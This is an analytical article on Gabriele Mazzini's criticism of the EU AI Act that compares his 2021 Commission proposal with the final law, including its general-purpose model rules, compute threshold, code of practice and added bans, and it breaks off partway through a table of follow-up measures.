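# Gabriele Mazzini's criticism of the EU AI Act

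## Mazzini's role and the law they first drafted

Gabriele Mazzini is a lawyer who led the drafting of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The law, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024. Since then they have argued that the final text departs from the proposal by regulating AI models as well as uses of AI, widening the law's scope, and leaving essential details to later documents. By September 2025 Mazzini wanted the law stopped or substantially changed.

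Other people had been making similar complaints for years. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Fredrik Erixon found the interview Mazzini gave that September remarkable because the speaker had been the Act's "architect and lead author", not because of its content. Much of the criticism's weight depends on that role, so it matters what a lead author of an EU law does and what the first draft contained.

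### From liability law to the AI proposal

Mazzini studied law in Milan, earned a doctorate in criminal law at Pavia and a master's degree at Harvard, and is qualified to practise in Italy and New York. They began working for the EU in 2001, held posts at the European Parliament and the Court of Justice, and moved to the United States in 2009. According to EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*, they worked in New York as associate general counsel of the Millennium Villages Project, an anti-poverty programme built around science and technology, and advised start-ups on emergency communications and smart energy. Mazzini says their interest in technology policy began in those years.

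Mazzini joined the Commission in 2017, when, by their own account, AI was not yet a buzzword. They first worked on who is liable when a robot or a connected device causes harm. In Brave's podcast episode *The EU's AI Act*, Mazzini describes spending weekends over several months working out how AI affected other fields of law, such as privacy, fundamental rights, product safety and consumer protection. The result was a long paper on AI and EU law, which Aurora Live's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024) dates to 2018. A different department ended up leading the work on the Act, but Mazzini believes the Commission asked them to join that work because of the paper.

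Mazzini remained concerned with the paper's subject, the law that already applied to AI. Erixon remembers him pointing out in the early discussions that the Act's effects would depend on many other bodies of regulation. Erixon adds that the analyses behind the 2021 proposal contained very little on this, which would make the gap a weakness of the original draft too.

Since leaving, Mazzini has been a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab and speaks and advises on AI regulation.

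### What a lead author decides

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text.

Mazzini worked at the first of these stages. They told Brave that they shut themselves in at home for about two weeks and worked out the whole structure of the Act. Colleagues in the Commission checked whether the concepts were sound. Mazzini and a couple of others then divided up the drafting, with Mazzini responsible for keeping it consistent, and the Commission adopted the result as its own. "Lead author" is a fair description of Mazzini's role in the proposal, but not in the final law.

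The proposal's requirements for risky systems came largely from an expert group of about 52 people from industry, universities and civil society, which the Commission had set up in 2018 and 2019. Mazzini said of those requirements in an April 2024 talk, "Here we have not invented anything," according to a machine-made transcript, Diplo's *Session-Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024).

Mazzini continued to work on the Act after 2021. As team leader, Mazzini followed the text through the negotiations and advised Parliament and Council on reaching a deal. Mazzini had no vote on the changes they now criticise, but saw at close range how others made them. That makes Mazzini a well-informed witness but hardly a disinterested one, since they are comparing their own draft with other people's revisions of it.

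### Four levels of risk

The draft's central idea was a risk-based approach, in which the rules for an AI system depend on what people use it for and how much harm that use could do.

| Level | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, which rates people by their supposed trustworthiness | Ban |
| High risk | Software that screens job applicants | Permission to sell only after the system meets set requirements and passes an assessment |
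| Transparency risk | A chatbot | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No binding rules, though companies may follow voluntary codes |

The first three examples are Mazzini's. The spam filter comes from The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance*, an article on the final law. That law kept the same bottom level. The levels can overlap. For example, a recruitment tool that interviews candidates through a chatbot would have to meet both the high-risk and the transparency rules.

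The Commission proposed four bans. One of them, on police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, had exceptions and became one of the most disputed parts of the text. Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product already under EU rules, such as a medical device, a toy or a machine, if the product needs certification by an outside body. The second covers stand-alone software. The drafters named eight broad areas, including employment, education, migration and law enforcement, and listed particular uses under each. Within these areas, only the listed uses are high-risk, such as software that screens job candidates or evaluates workers. The Commission can update the list of uses without a new law, but it cannot change the eight areas. Mazzini saw this power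 as a way to keep the Act current.

For the provider of a recruitment system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, the path to a sale runs as follows:

1. The provider builds the system to meet requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
2. Because the legal text states these requirements in general terms, the provider can turn to harmonised standards, technical documents from European standards bodies. A provider that follows them benefits from a presumption of compliance.
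3. Before the sale, a conformity assessment verifies that the system meets the requirements.
4. The provider puts the CE mark on the system, the same mark that toys and machinery carry.
5. The system can then circulate throughout the EU, and no member state may add requirements of its own. National authorities police the market afterwards and can demand data and documentation, and in certain cases the source code.

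### "99% product legislation"

EU product law has long worked this way, and Mazzini's description of the draft refers to that tradition. In *EU AI Act*, a set of slides from 22 August 2025, Mazzini (2025) calls the proposal "99% product legislation" with some rules for banned and transparency-related uses attached, all of them simple except the biometric ban. The 99% figure is not literal, and in April 2024 Mazzini put the share of the Act devoted to high-risk systems at 90%.

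The label does describe the kind of law Mazzini had in mind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to the processing of personal data, while the AI Act applies to placing a system on the EU market. Answering a student's question in April 2024, Mazzini reasoned that a European company could build a high-risk system, sell it only outside the EU and not be subject to the Act. Mazzini had not considered the case before and thought that prohibited systems might be an exception.

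Applying product rules to pure software was new, and Mazzini says the drafters knew it would have "a price to pay in terms of implementation". The Commission expected the standards to take time, so it asked the standards bodies to start work before the law existed. The 2021 draft therefore depended on technical documents that nobody had written yet. Mazzini chose part of that dependence himself, which has to be considered in any complaint that the final Act leaves too much for later.

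The Act's horizontal form also dates from the first draft, which set one framework for nearly every sector of the economy but left out military uses. Parliament and Council later added to the list of regulated uses. In 2025 Mazzini told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that the Act was "perhaps too broad" and that a more sector-specific approach could have eased the burden on small makers of recruitment software.

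### Why uses, and why trust

Mazzini told Aurora Live that regulating AI technology as such "did not make sense". The same technique can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, so a rule aimed at the technique would burden both. Regulating specific uses instead lets the legislator step in only where there is a risk. Mazzini also wanted the rules to last, because technology changes faster than legislatures can act. A rule about screening job applicants should outlast whichever kind of software does the screening. Mazzini was not attached to the exact number of risk levels and says the drafters could have arranged them differently.

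The draft also rested on a theory of how AI spreads, which Mazzini summarises in his slides as "trust as enabler". The theory was that people hesitate to use AI in sensitive areas such as medicine or credit because they cannot judge whether it is safe. If someone has checked a system before any damage occurs, people can trust it and will then adopt it, so regulation creates demand. The Commission paired this "ecosystem of trust" with an "ecosystem of excellence", its term for spending on research, skills and testing facilities. The second commercial argument was that a single market with one set of rules, instead of separate German, French and Italian ones, lets developers sell more widely at lower cost.

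The single-market argument is familiar from decades of EU product law. The claim about trust is harder to assess because Mazzini offers it as a premise and cites no data showing that certification raises adoption. Mazzini has also acknowledged drawbacks to regulation, telling Sampsa Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (2024) that "any rule is a constraint" and that preventing harm early may mean losing some innovation. Mazzini contrasted this approach with that of the United States, which lets products reach the market and leaves people to seek remedies in court. For the theory to work, the gain in trust has to exceed the cost of compliance, and companies have to be able to tell what compliance requires. Mazzini's later objections largely concern the second condition.

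### From White Paper to law

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission began with a White Paper, which suggests ideas for a law and invites comment. *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024) includes an account of most of the steps since by Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official.

| Date | Step |
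|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes the proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament adopts the agreed text |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the law in its Official Journal |
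| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force |

Parliament started late, appointing its two lead negotiators only in early 2022 because a special committee on AI was still finishing a report. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, before Parliament had a position. By the time it had one, the negotiators were working on rules for general-purpose AI models that the Commission had not proposed. The last round of talks ran almost without a break from 6 to 8 December 2023.

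### When the criticism began

Mazzini had reservations about the Act before leaving the Commission. In the Brave interview, recorded after the political agreement but before the final votes, they questioned whether a law should have specific rules for a type of technology such as generative AI. In the April 2024 talk, they defended some of the Act's vagueness as deliberate, since general wording ages better, but said that "too much of it is the result of the process". They were still a Commission official speaking in public, which may explain the mild tone.

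In conversations with Samila on 21 June and 1 July 2024, Mazzini still broadly defended the Act but was not sure it had found the right balance for small companies. They thought the legislators could have been bolder, for instance by exempting some businesses from some rules until they reached a certain size. Mazzini also argued that being first gave the EU an advantage, because companies and governments elsewhere would have to take its rules into account.

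A sharper remark attributed to Mazzini was in print by August 2024. On 17 September, Mathilde Androuët, a French member of the European Parliament, reported in a written question to the Commission, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), that he had "apparently" said "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". She cited a Bloomberg column, Lionel Laurent's *Europe Has US Tech in Its Sights. It Might Miss* (2024), which is dated 1 August in her question and 2 August in a library catalogue. The remark cannot be traced further back, though Laurent may have been quoting another newspaper. The exact wording is also uncertain because the English text of Androuët's question may be a translation from French.

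According to the programme notes for SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024), a podcast episode recorded in Vienna, worries about implementation and European competitiveness "led him to quit his job". The notes paraphrase the conversation and may well reflect something Mazzini said in it, but Mazzini's written interviews do not include this explanation. Mazzini told Spence about a long process with its frustrations and a text that had "evolved significantly" by the time they left, but gave no reason for leaving. In November 2024, they mentioned the departure to Aurora Live only in passing. It is plausible that Mazzini resigned over the Act, but the claim rests on the podcast's summary.

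In that November interview, Mazzini still advised companies to help clarify the rules, and hoped that clearer rules would soon let them spend less on compliance and more on AI skills. Ten months later, in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Mazzini called for the law to be halted and mainly criticized its rules for general-purpose models.

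## The objection to regulating general-purpose models

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Mazzini's objection to regulating them is based on the 2021 draft's principle that risk depends on use. The same model can summarise a doctor's notes or write a fraudster's emails. Because it has no single use, a legislator cannot assign it to one of the Act's risk levels. Any duties on the model must then be based on something other than the risk of a particular use, which is a departure from the risk-based approach.

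Mazzini also objects that legislators added the rules in haste, left them vague and made the Act harder to keep up to date. These objections could be valid even if the argument from use fails.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral, made the same argument about use during the negotiations in 2023. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He also compared models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people can write malware in it. The engine is an awkward example because EU law sets emission limits for some engines before anyone installs them in a machine, since the exhaust is harmful whatever the machine does. The argument therefore depends largely on whether AI models have harmful properties of that kind.

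Legal scholars largely accept Mazzini's description of what happened to the Act. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe a law built on product safety, with later-drafted provisions on general-purpose AI that depart from that framework. *Truly risk based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the new category "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach". Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, agree that general-purpose AI is hard to fit into any risk category but are less troubled by it. They see a shift from reactive to proactive regulation and think the Act could become a global benchmark if the EU enforces it well.

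### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the elections

In an interview published in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 12 September 2025, Mazzini explained how the rules arose. The fullest English account of the interview is Silicon Continent's blog post *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which mixes his answers with its own argument, so it is not always clear whose view a sentence expresses.

According to the post, the Council was a week from finalising its position when ChatGPT appeared. The launch created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk was among the signatories. Later that year von der Leyen warned that AI might lead to human extinction. Lawmakers attached a new section to a nearly finished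 law instead of starting a separate process, and they did not adapt the risk levels to it. The terms of the Commission and Parliament were due to end in spring 2024, and Mazzini recalled that "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". Erixon summarises the interview similarly but misdates ChatGPT's launch to early 2024.

Mazzini had made the same point to Global Views Monthly, a Taiwanese magazine. In the excerpt TVBS News published as *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act*, he said that without ChatGPT the GPAI chapter "would never have existed". The article traces the idea of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, to the pause letter and to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023.

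The dates support the charge of haste, at least for the systemic-risk rules. Mazzini told Samila in 2024 that negotiators had to decide "very quickly" how to separate models with systemic risk from the rest, and that Biden's order played a key role in their thinking. They reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, 39 days after the order.

### Two tiers of duties

The result was a set of duties for all GPAI models and a further set for models with systemic risk. The Act defines a GPAI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* refers to guidelines with a more practical test, which covers models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

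| Duty of the provider | Models covered | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | All GPAI models | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | All GPAI models | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | All GPAI models | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All GPAI models | No |
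| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Systemic risk only | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Systemic risk only | No |
| Track and report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | No |
| Maintain adequate cybersecurity | Systemic risk only | No |

The technical documentation must cover training, testing and evaluation results, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 53*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see it. The copyright policy must identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. Providers of models with systemic risk must also carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly, and assess risks from a model's development, sale and use, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations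 of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

A model can enter the upper tier in two ways. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Providers can contest the presumption by showing that their model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission rejects arguments it finds too weak, and the duties then continue to apply, according to the article of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

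Mazzini's argument from use applies best to the lower tier. The provider of a small model with no dangerous abilities must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and neither duty varies with risk. The upper tier's duties do depend on risk, but on the risk from what a model can do rather than from how people use it.

### Working out the threshold

Developers can estimate whether a model will cross the line with a common rule of thumb:

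**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
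|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first two models would probably have similar abilities, but the law presumes systemic risk only for the second. The third is the same size as the first but exceeds the threshold because it was trained on more text. Ho Chih-hsing, a legal scholar at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, raised a similar problem in the TVBS News article. The criterion puts GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5 in the upper tier, and Ho asked what justified the distinction.

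Mazzini told Samila that compute was "the only somewhat clear criterion" available, and did not present the number as a precise measure of danger. The negotiators understood compute as a combined measure of model size and the amount of training data. The Act's preamble, included in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, treats training compute as an approximation of capability and states that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market.

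That last point supports Mazzini's case because it implies that a regulator learns a good deal from how a model is used. Compute can still work as a first filter, since a developer knows the total before release, whereas evaluating capabilities takes time and produces disputed results. Any numerical threshold will put some similar models on opposite sides, which is why the Act lets providers rebut the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold.

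The threshold may become outdated as technology advances. In 2024 Mazzini called the power to change it "a crucial element" for keeping the law up to date, and observed that a large model from two years earlier no longer counted as large. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that does not require reopening the whole law. By November 2024, however, Mazzini told Aurora Live that regulating foundation models, another name for GPAI models, worked against future-proofing, and questioned whether progress would continue to depend on more data and computing power.

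The threshold has not changed so far. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more models that are no longer at the frontier. It can also miss a smaller model that achieves similar results through better methods, or one that becomes more capable by doing more computation when it answers. The law lets the Commission correct both errors, so the greater weakness is that it may not do so.

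Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) criticises the EU for not addressing this problem when it amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Raposo argues that only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses the threshold. That seems overstated for companies training a model from scratch, because they know both numbers in the formula. The complaint is fairer from anyone who works with another company's model and does not know how that company trained it.

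### What the Council drafted before ChatGPT

The Council had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT launched, so the claim that the GPAI chapter would not exist without ChatGPT needs qualifying.

The Council of the EU's first approach to general-purpose systems was close to Mazzini's. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, included a new article written by the Slovenian presidency, which was chairing the talks. Under this article, a general-purpose system had no "intended purpose" in the legal sense, and selling or using one did not by itself trigger any requirements. A company that put such a system to a regulated use would take on the provider's duties.

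France took over the presidency and reversed this within six months. Its draft of 13 May 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022) applied many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use. These included risk management, data governance, technical documentation and robustness, but not logging or human oversight. The rules covered open-source software and systems sold as pre-trained models. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies. It also exempted providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

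The Czech presidency kept the principle but postponed its application. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Commission would first consult, carry out a detailed impact assessment and adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems. It would have 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt the resulting measures. Member states' ambassadors agreed this text unanimously on 18 November 2022, 12 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

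Industry had also made Mazzini's objection by then. In a statement on the Council text dated 30 November, the day of ChatGPT's launch, BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' organisations, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Mazzini's 2025 slides leave this episode out, and their summary of the legislative process lists the regulation of foundation models under Parliament's position but not under the Council's.

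Still, the Council's earlier rules differed from those in the final Act, as they had no compute threshold or systemic-risk tier. They applied because a system might end up in a high-risk use, which kept some connection to the original risk levels. Parliament's version of June 2023 covered foundation models before anyone built them into a system, and it put the requirements directly in the law, according to a 2023 note from the Council of the EU.

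Mazzini is therefore right that the chapter in its present form came after ChatGPT, but plans to regulate general-purpose AI already existed. The Czech text also strengthens the complaint about haste, because the Council had agreed to study the effects before deciding how the requirements should apply. A year later, the negotiators wrote binding duties without waiting for that study.

### The case for rules on models

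The French draft already contained one argument for placing duties on developers. A company that turns a general-purpose system into recruitment software must meet the high-risk requirements, but it did not choose the training data and may know little about how the developer tested the system. The draft therefore required the original provider to share information and cooperate. This duty supports regulating uses, because the company responsible for a use cannot comply without that information.

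Parliament took the idea further with an approach that covers the whole chain from developer to final product, as Gstrein and colleagues describe, drawing on an account by the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner. If a model handles some languages poorly or is biased, every product built on it may have the same defect. Testing the model once, early on, could be cheaper than leaving hundreds of companies to find the defect separately, and the developer could correct it for all of them.

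A second argument is that some abilities are dangerous across many settings. Gstrein and colleagues list cyber attacks among the main risks of general-purpose AI. Models that help a company write text and code can also help criminals prepare large-scale phishing or ransomware attacks, and users have found ways around developers' safeguards.

Rules based on use are poorly suited to an ability like this. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to a provider that gives its product an intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A criminal who uses a general-purpose model to attack a hospital will not declare that purpose or apply for a conformity assessment. Criminal law can punish the attack afterwards, but the developer can find the ability before release, restrict access and build in safeguards. In March 2025 Mazzini told Spence that some policymakers had focused too much on "extreme,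 hypothetical risks". That criticism applies less to phishing and ransomware, which are familiar crimes.

The argument has limits. Companies that build on a model can also test their own products, add filters and sometimes retrain the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, it cannot recall every copy or stop people from removing the safeguards. Cyber attacks are also a narrower problem than systemic risk, which under the Act includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The risk of misuse is a good reason to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, but it is no reason for the copyright duties and only a weak one for documentation duties on small models.

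### The code of practice and enforcement

In his slides, Mazzini describes the GPAI rules as vague, with "essential details" left to the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance. His criticism applies most clearly to the upper tier. Article 55 requires a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not explain how much testing is enough or when a remaining risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in the code.

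The Commission published the final code in July 2025, after months of negotiation and only weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) describes the code's detailed expectations on transparency, copyright and systemic risk. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those in the upper tier.

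Providers may decline to sign the code, but they still have to comply with the law. Under the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider in the upper tier can rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying. In practice this gives the voluntary code considerable weight, because it is the clearest available account of what the Commission expects.

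The arrangement raises both practical and constitutional questions. While the code was still a draft, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, cited settled case law that reserves the essential rules of a subject for the legislature. Mazzini had described the same constraint to Samila in 2024. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Flores Moleón (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies under supervision gain too much influence over the rules. Mazzini's own draft also relied on European standards to be written later.

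Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the GPAI duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

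## The objection to wider scope and unfinished rules

Mazzini argues that the legislators made the rest of the Act, outside its chapter on GPAI, too broad and left too much of it unfinished. Mazzini's August 2025 slides list more bans, more high-risk uses, more duties for organisations that use AI, more elaborate supervision and an unsettled relationship with other EU laws. Mazzini told Spence that Parliament and Council "kept adding to it" when they should have been refining the text.

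A comparison of the two texts supports most of that list. It also shows two changes that reduced the Act's scope, an exemption from high-risk status and a narrower definition of AI. Mazzini's overall assessment doesn't mention either change.

| Subject | Commission proposal (2021) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Four (Article 5) | Eight (Article 5) |
| High-risk uses | Eight areas; every listed use is high-risk (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Same eight areas, more uses, but some systems are exempt (Article 6(2) and (3), Annex III) |
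| Duties on deployers | Follow instructions, monitor the system, keep logs (Article 29) | Also inform workers, assess effects on fundamental rights, explain decisions (Articles 26, 27 and 86) |
| Governance | European board and national authorities (Articles 56 and 59) | Also an AI Office, a scientific panel and an advisory forum (Articles 64 to 70) |
| Definition of AI | Software built with listed techniques; the Commission can update the list (Articles 3(1) and 4, Annex I) | General definition that only a new law can change (Article 3(1)) |

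A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer that buys recruitment software. The 2021 text called it a "user".

### What the legislators added and removed

The four original bans covered harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and real-time biometric identification by police. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2024), also bans predicting solely from a profile that someone will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in education, and inferring traits such as race from biometric data. It extends the ban on social scoring to private companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images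 of people without their consent, bringing the total to ten.

The new bans cover less than one might expect from their number. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts. In January 2024 the Council of the EU's presidency called the biometric categorisation ban "very limited", though it had reason to play the bans down because it was asking member states to approve the deal.

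The list of high-risk uses in Annex III grew from 21 entries to 25. The additions include pricing life and health insurance, monitoring students for cheating, and influencing elections. The legislators also added emotion recognition and biometric categorisation where the Act does not ban them, and removed some police uses, including deepfake detection and searches of large datasets for crime patterns.

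Article 6(3) is the larger change. In the 2021 draft, any system intended for a listed use was high-risk. Now a provider can avoid that status if the system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result;
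- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that finds duplicate job applications could qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exemption brings the law closer to Mazzini's risk-based approach because it depends on what a system contributes to a decision. It also makes classification less certain, since the provider assesses its own system and an authority may later disagree. The provider must also document its reasoning and register the system.

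The additions for deployers are easier to see. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Someone significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. The Council of the EU called this a "light version" of the duty. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses by banks and insurers. It covers only matters that other laws do not already cover.

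Mazzini counts these duties as added complexity, yet they follow from his own premise that risk depends on use. The developer of a recruitment tool does not know how much weight an employer will give its scores, or who will apply for the job. *Recital 93* (Mishcon de Reya), in the Act's preamble, gives the same reason, that deployers are best placed to understand how a system will actually be used and to spot risks the developer missed. The duties may be a bigger problem for the single-market argument. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* interprets Article 27 as a minimum that national authorities may exceed when they scrutinise public-sector deployers. If so, the duty could differ between countries.

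The draft defined AI using an annex of techniques that included statistical methods, search and optimisation, so it covered a good deal of ordinary software. The final definition is narrower. It depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs, and the preamble excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. However, the Commission has lost the power to update the definition. The list of delegated powers in recital 173 does not mention it, so the Commission can only interpret it through guidelines. This is a loss of flexibility, though a list of techniques would have needed updating more often than a general description does. Such a list also fitted poorly with Mazzini's view that the law should not target technology as such.

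### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Mazzini told Spence that it was "problematic due to its rigidity" and argued that emotion recognition could help teachers keep students engaged, adapt lessons to them and support their mental health. Mazzini acknowledged that the exception covers uses linked to health, but considered the ban unnecessary because the GDPR already regulates profiling, and would have preferred safeguards that regulators could adapt.

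Parliament had doubts about the technology itself. Karen Melchior, who negotiated for the liberal Renew group in the Legal Affairs committee, calls emotion recognition "pseudo-scientific" in *AI Act*. Recital 44 of the Act makes this argument more fully, stating that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even the same person is inconsistent. It adds that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Eunews that the ban was one of the worker protections Parliament had put into the text.

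Mazzini's two objections are in tension, because if the GDPR already prevented everything the ban prevents, the ban would not deprive anyone of a useful tool. The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data if it has a legal basis and follows certain rules. Its limits on automated decisions apply to decisions made without human involvement, so they may not cover a screen that shows a teacher which students look bored. The Act prohibits that screen whatever safeguards the school adopts. The ban therefore goes beyond data protection law, and the remaining dispute is over whether it prevents anything valuable.

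Mazzini suggests that emotion recognition could have benefits in schools, but he offers no evidence that it improves learning. If the systems cannot read emotions reliably, schools lose little from the ban. His objection that the ban is too rigid is stronger, because the technology could improve. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing, but changing it requires new legislation.

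Campaigners have criticised the rules as too weak. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi before the Act passed, complained that the draft left the emotion recognition market largely untouched. An opinion piece covered in Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* objected that police and migration authorities could still use the technology. A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action under any of them, so it is not yet clear from practice whether the rules are too weak.

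### Inferring race from biometric data

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* gives the example of deducing someone's race from their voice. In the second part of the interview with Spence, Mazzini asked what happens if a system must detect race to correct racial bias, and answered that the rule "applies regardless of context or outcome".

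The wording of the article contradicts that answer. The ban excludes the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", so a company may label lawfully obtained test images by race to check whether its face recognition software makes more mistakes with Black people than with white people. The ban also does not stop a company from inferring sex or age to test for bias, because neither is on the list of traits.

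The company still needs permission under data protection law, which restricts the use of data about race. Article 10(5) gives that permission to providers of high-risk systems when they strictly need the data to detect and correct bias and cannot do so with other data, such as synthetic data. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's 2021 draft contained a version of this provision, so Mazzini and the other drafters had anticipated the problem.

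Article 10(5) left out deployers and the providers of other systems. The 2026 amendments moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to both groups. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the technology industry association CCIA Europe welcomed the Commission's plan for this extension, while the consumer organisation BEUC worried about allowing such data to be used for all AI systems.

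Mazzini's example is more convincing for live systems. A video interview tool that inferred each applicant's race to check its own scores for bias would be categorising individuals. The exclusion for datasets would probably not apply, and Article 10(5) does not override the ban. The ban may therefore rule out this way of looking for bias, but the provider could still use the usual ones, such as asking applicants to state their ethnicity voluntarily or testing the tool on a labelled dataset.

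### More than 70 follow-up items

In August 2025 Mazzini counted over 70 follow-up items for the Commission to complete or oversee, on top of whatever the member states had to do. Their slides break down part of the total:

| Type of measure | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Powers to adopt delegated acts | 12 | Amend or supplement parts of the law |
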